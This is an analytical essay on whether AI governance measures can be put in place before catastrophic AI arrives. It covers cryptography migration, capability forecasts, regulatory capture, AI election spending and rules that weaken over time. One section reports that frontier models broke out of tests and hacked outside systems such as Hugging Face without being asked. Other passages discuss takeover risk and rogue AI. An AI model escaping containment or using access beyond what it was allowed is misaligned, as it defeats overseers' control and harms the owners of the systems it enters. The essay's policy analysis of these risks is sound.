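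| Who has to act | What they have to do | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| Authorities that vouch for websites | Replace certain elliptic-curve keys that Chrome will reject | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Switch their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google | Switch its own systems | 2029 |
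| US federal agencies | Switch the most important systems | 2030, or 2031 for digital signatures |
| British organisations | Switch the highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Reports differ on the federal deadline. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 for the whole transition, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives the dates in the table and 2035 for everything else.

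No single actor ran this response. Two companies found the problem, governments warned each other, and a browser maker used its power over websites. Like Critch's imagined immune system, the response spread protection across many owners, but here each owner had a good reason to take part. It could also happen quickly because the replacements were ready. The cryptographer Matthew Green had said in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The NCSC says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

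If another developer is six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, it could find the same weaknesses by the middle of 2027. The two companies should have switched by then, but many government systems will not have. Switching also does not protect messages that spies have already recorded and may decrypt later.

Secrecy protects people who haven't switched yet, but makes it harder for them to decide what to replace first. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the NSA's wording that the weaknesses probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, though neither company nor the government has confirmed this. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises NIST for naming no algorithms and warns that a panicked migration could bring down important systems. Soghoian is right that administrators need better guidance. The companies could perhaps name the algorithms without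 revealing the attack, but even the names would tell attackers where to look.

### Faster attackers and slow institutions

Attackers are using AI too. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models and exploited familiar weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models then solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw.

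Familiar weaknesses persist because organisations are slow to repair them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes this to years of "tech on the cheap". Even if organisations repair flaws faster, they can be exposed for longer if attackers speed up more. If an organisation takes 40 days to install a repair after a flaw becomes public, and attackers take 30 days to exploit it, the organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the repair time to 20 days and the attack time to one, the organisation is exposed for 19 days. Automatic updates can remove most of the delay for phones and browsers, but they are less useful for old hospital equipment or a water plant that can't shut down for maintenance.

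### Can defence keep up with out-of-control AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that defenders could protect the world even if most AI were trustworthy. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he imagines that careful developers know how to build safe AGI but careless ones keep releasing systems that nobody controls. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. The careful side would also have to obey laws, respect other people's property and get approval from humans who don't fully trust its AI, while an out-of-control system could steal, lie and hack. Responsible people might therefore refuse to use some of the most effective defences.

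One reply draws on Paul Christiano's 2019 strategy-stealing assumption. If well-intentioned people control 99% of the world's resources and have equally capable AI, they can copy any good strategy that an unaligned AI uses, and so keep roughly 99% of the influence. This argument is persuasive for a contest over money or power, but much less so if the other 1% of resources is enough to start a plague, because a rogue AI can't catch the disease and doesn't need to keep anyone alive.

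Defenders can also use their lead to prepare before a dangerous system exists, as they are now doing in cryptography. Chip controls would limit how many copies of itself a rogue system could run. Both measures would make Byrnes's scenario less likely, but they depend on careful developers staying ahead and governments enforcing the controls.

Byrnes's doubt is weakest for software and strongest for biology. Each extra bit in a well-designed encryption key doubles the work of trying every possible key while adding almost no work for the defender, and a company can send a fix to a billion phones in a few days. People's bodies can't be updated this way, so to stop an engineered plague, governments would need sensors that detect it early, masks and cleaner indoor air for billions of people, and factories ready to make a vaccine, with most of this in place before the first infection.

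## Whether the process can finish in time

A pivotal process succeeds only if its protections are working before someone can build AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows exactly when that AI could be built or when the laws, inspections, chip controls and defences will be complete. Forecasts and measurements give a range for the first date, and past campaigns give some idea of the second.

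### Forecasts of the danger

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode from late November, two guests compared forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He also sees a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is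 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better on a fixed supply of chips.

In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

These forecasts are for very capable AI, which may not arrive at the same time as AI that can cause a catastrophe. A system that helps someone engineer a plague could be dangerous earlier, and good defences could delay the danger. But even Erdil, the most relaxed of these forecasters, gives a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so by his estimate a plan that starts to work in 2029 has at least a one in five chance of coming too late.

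### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence for early dates comes from inside Anthropic. In its partly redacted study of the company, METR estimated that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace would take about 3.6 years at the bottom of that range and 17 months at the top.

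In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress would imply. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) A model's abilities depend on training compute and methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, which use chips. If chips and labour matter equally, methods speed up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so AI must be making researchers four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

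As in safety research, AI does much less well on work that can't be scored automatically. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

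Patel replies that AI research may not need much judgement. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions, and AI companies mostly care whether a new method works, which they can test. This argument is persuasive for finding more efficient training methods, but less persuasive for choosing what to test when each large experiment takes weeks and uses thousands of chips.

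Several recent forecasts have been too slow. In January Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These misses are a reason to plan for the early dates, though they don't prove that the next forecast will also be too slow.

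### How long protection has taken

The table counts from the first clear warning or proposal until the protection took effect. The start dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Warning or proposal | Main step | Protection takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaties** | | | | |
| Ozone | 1974 | Treaty signed in 1987 | 98% phase-out by 2009 | 35 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Treaty in force in 1970 | Slower spread, but arsenals remain | 25 years to the treaty |
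| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | Decision to draft rules in 2026 | Not yet | 13 years so far |
| **Eradication campaigns** | | | | |
| Smallpox | 1958 | Campaign from 1967 | Last natural case in 1977 | 19 years |
| Polio | 1988 | Campaign from 1988 | Not yet | 38 years so far |
| **Emergency programmes** | | | | |
| Illegal CFC-11 | 2018 | Chinese crackdown | Emissions down 26% in 2019 | About a year |
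| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 | Trials during 2020 | Britain began vaccinating in December 2020 | 11 months |
| Weak cryptography | Late 2026 | Early switch to existing replacements | Mid-2027 for two AI companies, 2030–31 for important US federal systems (planned) | Under a year to about 5 years |
| **AI laws** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Law in force in 2024 | Fines for developers of general-purpose models from August 2026 | Over 5 years |
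| SAFE AI Act, if passed in March 2027 | July 2026 | Passage | Routine tests from September 2028 | About 2 years |

If Erdil's median is right, governments have about 13 years, enough to repeat the EU's lawmaking twice or to run a campaign as long as the funded phase of the one against smallpox. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, AI research will be fully automated before the SAFE AI Act's routine tests begin, even if Congress passes the bill in March.

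The fast cases all relied on work done before the warning. A treaty already banned CFC-11, vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, and the cryptographic replacements were ready. The few months in the last column are only the time it took to use these existing tools.

### An early brake and a late one

Suppose danger is four years away at the current pace of AI progress, and the protections will take six years. If a measure halves the pace after one year, the remaining three years' worth of progress will take six years. Danger then arrives after seven years, one year after the protections. If the same measure starts after three years, the remaining year's worth of progress will take two years, so danger arrives after five years, one year before the protections.

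More generally, if danger is D years away and a measure cuts the pace to a fraction k at time t, danger arrives at t + (D − t)/k. If D = 4 and the process needs six years, halving the pace works only if it starts by the end of year two. Cutting the pace to a quarter works if it starts no later than four months into year four. Cutting it to three-quarters would fail even if it started today, because danger would arrive in five years and four months.

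These figures assume a steady pace, which is optimistic if AI is speeding up its own development. If the pace doubles every year, the same four years' worth of progress takes only 1.9 years. Halving the pace after year one would then delay danger by less than seven months, to about year two and a half, because the halved pace would keep doubling. A cap that held progress at half of today's pace from the same date would delay danger until just after year six. METR has observed one doubling, which isn't enough to establish a trend, but the example strongly supports limiting the pace itself. The fixed wait between models that Amodei wants in law comes closer to such a limit than a rule that companies spend a certain share of their effort on safety.

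### Building the brakes in advance

A government can prepare to slow AI down without deciding to do it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and considers the case for it quite strong. It would include registering chips, training inspectors, drafting the legal powers and testing ways to shut down a data centre. If an inspection system takes 24 months to set up and officials do 18 months of that work beforehand, they need only six months after an alarm. People who think a pause would be premature, as Erdil does, can still support this preparation.

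The ability to slow down also depends on security. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the results in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies would find it very hard to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Carlsmith's careful regime for approving new systems would have the same weakness if the systems' files were easy to steal.

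Slowing AI development delays whatever good safe superintelligence could do. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes might be 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks each added year would easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and concludes that the delay should last a few years at most.

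Emergency powers shorten the time between a decision and its effect. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power could work within days against a company that officials know about. It does little about a project nobody has found, and officials may hesitate to use it.

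An automatic trigger would remove some of that hesitation by settling in advance what evidence starts a slowdown. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress shows how such a trigger can lag. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold only in November, four months later. That is a third of the time that Christiano thinks may be left.

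Part of the difficulty is measuring AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, as METR's original data showed, the ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart.

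A cautious rule would start a slowdown when the top of the interval crosses the line, so it would produce some false alarms. These would do less harm if the first step were mild, such as a longer wait before the next model, and a halt followed only after more evidence. Someone other than the developer should judge whether the line has been crossed, since the developer has the most to lose from saying so.

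### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Many people hope that a frightening but survivable accident will make governments act. Critch's plan depends on evidence of this kind. The break-ins of 2026 are a fair test of that hope, because AI systems broke into real companies' computers without being asked to.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests.

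The first reactions were quick. Within two days, the House had a bill and the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). AI company employees published their letter about pacing a week after the disclosure. Seven weeks after the disclosure, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), and at about the same time the industry's leaders called for a slower pace.

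The binding response was much weaker. OpenAI released a more capable model six weeks after the disclosure. According to Newsroom America's summary, a late September MIT Technology Review article found that gaps in state AI laws left regulators relying on consumer protection statutes and lawsuits. The White House accord was voluntary. As of 5 December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response.

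This is disappointing but doesn't show that warnings are useless. Few legislatures pass a major law in four and a half months, and the incidents may have made the later federal bills stronger. They probably also helped bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI. So far, though, alarm has mostly led to inquiries, proposals and voluntary measures. It also didn't overcome the Trump administration's objection that China wouldn't pause.

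A worse accident might prompt a larger response. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. Effort on that scale could build inspection systems far faster than governments are building them now. But the plan would then depend on an accident that is bad enough to shock governments, mild enough to survive, and early enough for the response to matter. The faster AI improves, the less time there is for such an accident to happen. A government with finished plans and trained inspectors could make use of a smaller shock.

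### Can risk fall gradually?

Christiano's 2022 case against relying on a pivotal act was that AI systems too weak to take over can help lower the risk in many small steps. Some of these steps raise the level of ability a rogue AI would need to take over, which gives people time for the next step. Useful AI would therefore delay the danger as well as speed up protection. Christiano thought this could significantly postpone the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely.

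The usual reply is that partial protection fails if one uncontrolled project is enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose ten such projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing it in a given year, for a total risk of about 40% a year. If governments bring nine of them under control, the risk falls to 5% a year. But if it stays there, the chance of surviving falls to half in about 13.5 years.

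The example also assumes that the ten projects are equally dangerous. In practice, the one that avoids control may be the most reckless, in which case controlling the other nine helps much less. If it is far behind the others, controlling them at least gains time until it catches up.

No single measure has to be decisive, as Christiano argues, but his critics are right that the measures together must eventually either reach every project that could cause the catastrophe or defend against it. Gradual progress can achieve this only if there is enough time, and Christiano now doubts that there will be without a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts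 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is the closest any of the companies has come to doing so.

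## Capture, erosion and fragmentation

Protections that are ready in time can still stop working later. Companies can capture their regulators, rules can erode, and fragmentation can let dangerous work move to wherever the rules are weakest.

### How companies influence their regulators

Economists first described capture as a way for established companies to keep competitors out by persuading officials to adopt rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines it more broadly, as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. This definition excludes failed lobbying and bad policies that industry didn't influence.

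In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Most did not think that companies had captured American policy by then, but many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. They mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, not rules that were too strict. Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider.

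AI regulators are especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies control most of the resources (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). An official who has to decide whether a new model is dangerous needs the developer's test results, and may need the developer's staff to explain them. The official can end up sharing the company's view of the risk without anyone acting corruptly.

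*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as one reason against a central government regulator, and proposes private governance instead. But private inspectors face a similar problem if developers choose and pay them, because a strict inspector may lose customers. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would be less exposed to this pressure if the government assigned them to companies and paid them from a levy on the whole industry.

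*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found less evidence of capture than one might expect. Companies cited less evidence than other commenters, whereas they should have cited more if they were swamping officials with technical material. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

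This is good evidence against one kind of capture, but public comments are only the most visible way to reach officials. Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Citations also can't show what a company left out. The most important evidence about frontier models is often internal to the developer, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its report.

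Staff who move between governments and companies are another channel for capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Ten were prominent revolving-door cases, six of them in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office. The best-known European example is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who became a Mistral adviser and shareholder.

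The total of 249 is a poor measure of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues don't present it as one. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they took from a systematic search of Reuters. The two readers of each article agreed completely on 21 of the 100 before they discussed their differences.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of industry, and requiring more transparency about contacts with companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also calls for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. A long waiting period before officials may join a company would also help, but it could deter the engineers a regulator most needs to hire. Expertise seems the most important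 remedy, because an agency that can run its own tests doesn't have to take a developer's word for the results.

### Election money

AI companies and their backers also tried to influence who makes the laws. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), they gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November 2026 US elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

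The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

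*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million spent on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker that puts the total at $72.3 million, of which groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million (about 61%) and their opponents $27.9 million. Both counts cover only direct spending on federal races, so they leave out, for example, the money Leading the Future gave to a group supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, which Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes.

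The most expensive fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped one critic get into Congress instead of another.

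Most of the Republicans backed by either camp lost in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates favoured by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. More than a quarter of the $250 million was cryptocurrency money for a single race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI. Voters were also angry about data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are more cautious because more voters cited other issues, such as the cost of living.

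The AI groups' spending can buy influence even if their candidates lose contested races. Sledge found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donation can't change the result but may earn the winner's goodwill. A large fund can also discourage legislators from proposing bills, though nobody can count how many bills are dropped for this reason.

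Lobbying continues between elections. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two labs spent a record $3.17 million combined in the second quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) describes a further jump as regulation came closer. These companies spend billions on chips, so they could easily spend much more on lobbying.

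Because the companies disagree, their political spending partly cancels out, especially on whether federal law should override state laws. This doesn't protect against capture where their interests coincide. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably both oppose a rule that made them publish their training methods. A company that funds a campaign for stricter rules may also prefer rules that it already meets and its rivals don't.

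### Rules that weaken over time

California's SB 53 is weaker than an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and from 2026 they would have needed an independent audit every year. The bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

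Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of a fixed compute threshold, but it supports covering more models rather than reducing developers' duties. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonable risk.

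New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments cut the fines by 90%, removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and delayed its start to January 2027. They eroded the law but also reduced fragmentation by bringing it much closer to California's.

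The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies had expected to comply from August 2026, but the proposal would move some dates to December 2027 and others to August 2028. This matters little for catastrophic risk, since the duties on developers of the most capable models stayed on schedule, but it shows that a legislature can postpone a rule before anyone has tried it. Birhane and colleagues blame industry calls to "simplify" the Act, and also cite a British AI bill that has yet to appear.

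A rule lasts only if its supporters defeat every attempt to repeal it. If the chance of repeal is 10% each year, the rule has about a 35% chance of still being in force after ten years.

Companies' own policies can include terms that allow them to erode. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic, which withdrew its promise to pause, now makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

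Such clauses let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 90, 80 and 40 out of 100, and each year the two careful ones move halfway towards the lowest score. They score 65 and 60 after one year, and about 53 and 50 after two. Both have stayed more protective than the careless developer, as OpenAI promised to do, but they have lost most of their lead.

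A legal minimum would prevent the worst of this, because no company could go below it whatever its rivals did. Someone other than the developer could also decide whether a rival's conduct justifies a change, and the change could expire after a few months unless that person renewed it. For laws, an early start date probably helps too, because companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to want the same burden on their competitors.

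### Gaps between jurisdictions

An AI company can often satisfy several state laws by following the strictest, though companies often complain about having to follow many different ones. If a company reports incidents by New York's deadline, for example, it also meets California's longer one. Gaps between rules endanger safety, unlike overlaps, which cost money. When the United States restricted chip sales to China, for example, Chinese companies rented the same chips in Southeast Asia.

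The federal government has tried several times to remove the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate struck it out, 99 to 1. An attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome.

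A president can't repeal a state's law, although Birhane and colleagues describe this order as a ban on state regulation. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. Still, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He later won a state Senate race in which he criticised the AI super PACs, and he plans to keep working on AI policy.

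A national law could close the gaps between states if it set a minimum that states were free to exceed. The three main federal proposals of December 2026 do this. A national law that also set a maximum would replace several modest protections with one, and the whole country would depend on it even if it was weak. States can also act when Congress doesn't, as they have on frontier AI since 2025.

Fragmentation between countries is harder to fix. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The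 British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

The refusal did little direct harm, because the declaration was not binding and contained little about catastrophic risk. It mattered more as a signal to governments deciding whether to cooperate, because the country with the strongest AI companies had announced that it was more worried about regulation than about the risks. The United States signed a declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but that was also voluntary.

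Several forums now compete to set the rules for AI. The G7 group of rich democracies has a code of conduct for AI developers but doesn't include China. In July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. The United Nations includes both China and the United States, but in September 2025 an American official told it that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Britain hopes to use the G20 for its Manchester Compact, and the United States and China have a separate dialogue.

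Having many forums is useful if each does a different job. It becomes a problem when governments can choose whichever has the weakest requirements, or when one country's regulator would accept a safety case that another's would reject. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Trade measures like those of the Montreal Protocol could give countries outside an agreement a reason to join it.

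### Why extra layers may add little

Supporters of a pivotal process often reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect, because others will catch what it misses. Three independent safeguards that each work 80% of the time all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if there is also a 10% chance of one event that disables all three, the chance of total failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 11%.

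| Safeguards, each 80% reliable | No common cause of failure | 1% chance of a common cause | 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 21% | 28% |
| Two | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| Three | 0.8% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Five | 0.03% | 1% | 10% |

In the last column, going from three safeguards to five barely reduces the risk of total failure. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce that risk to under 6% with only three safeguards.

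Many safeguards in the present system could fail from a common cause. The US government runs the export controls and the review of new models, can challenge state laws in court, and negotiates with China. A president who decided that safety rules were making the US lose the AI race could weaken all of these within months. A large improvement in training methods could be as serious, because it would undermine the compute thresholds that California's law, the European AI Act, the November chip rule and the draft treaties all use.

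One failure can also make others more likely. If the first of the three safeguards has a 20% chance of failing, and its failure raises the chance of failure for each of the others from 20% to 50%, all three fail 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), even without a common cause. This could happen if a company that escapes regulation in one country gives companies elsewhere a reason to demand the same freedom.

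The best additional safeguard is therefore one that depends on different people and measurements from those already in place. European officials can order a model off the European market regardless of who is US president, and a whistleblower can report a dangerous project that stays below every compute threshold. Better software security would still help if both the regulators and the thresholds failed.

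### The dangers of a regime that works

A system of restraint strong enough to resist capture, erosion and fragmentation could itself become dangerous. Carlsmith, who supports serious efforts at restraint, worries most that it would concentrate power.

He doesn't think ordinary domestic regulation has to do so. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies can compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse a company's next model without controlling it. Its staff would see company secrets, but a government can hire neutral people and punish those who leak.

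Nobody fills that neutral role between rival countries. If an American developer had to show an international body that its next system was safe, it might have to reveal its best methods. The US government would assume that any Chinese staff at the body would pass them on, and that a secret Chinese project could use them. Such a leak would shorten the time the restraint was supposed to gain. The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also approve no new systems, or let one country decide and force the others to accept its decisions.

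Carlsmith expects these difficulties to push governments towards a single international project or enforcement by one country with overwhelming military power, perhaps based on AI. Either could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Carlsmith is wary of such plans even when the dominant country is a democracy. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much more frightening than monitoring chips.

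Uncontrolled development could concentrate power too, in a company or a government that gets far ahead. A slowdown would give courts, legislatures and other countries time to prepare for that. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. The answer seems to depend heavily on the type of restraint, since a public licensing law leaves many companies in business and a single world project doesn't.

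Restraint could also favour authoritarian states, if democracies regulate themselves and their rivals don't, or if a treaty gives those rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. If a slowdown reduced the chance of extinction by five percentage points but made lasting authoritarian rule four points more likely, it would be worthwhile unless such rule were more than 1.25 times as bad as extinction. With a 20-point increase instead, the slowdown would be a mistake if such rule were more than a quarter as bad as extinction.

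A strict enough ban could prevent the safety research it was meant to make time for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would accept this, because they think people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith replies that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, longer than he expects a ban to hold. He wants restraint to leave room for research on real AI systems, including research by AI. That research would need a lot of computing power, which governments could set aside in monitored data centres.

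To limit abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making it transparent, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. How well this division works depends on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies each have a 10% chance of voting to let a dangerous project continue, and a 10% chance of voting to halt a safe one, perhaps to help a favoured company.

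| Votes needed to halt a project | Chance that a dangerous project continues | Chance that a safe project is halted |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 27% | 0.1% |

Majority rule among three bodies protects fairly well against both wrong approvals and wrong halts, but only if the bodies err independently. If one government appoints all three, they may provide little more protection than a single body would. Where a wrong approval could be irreversible and a wrong halt lasts only a few weeks, it makes sense to let any one body order a short halt and require a majority to extend it.

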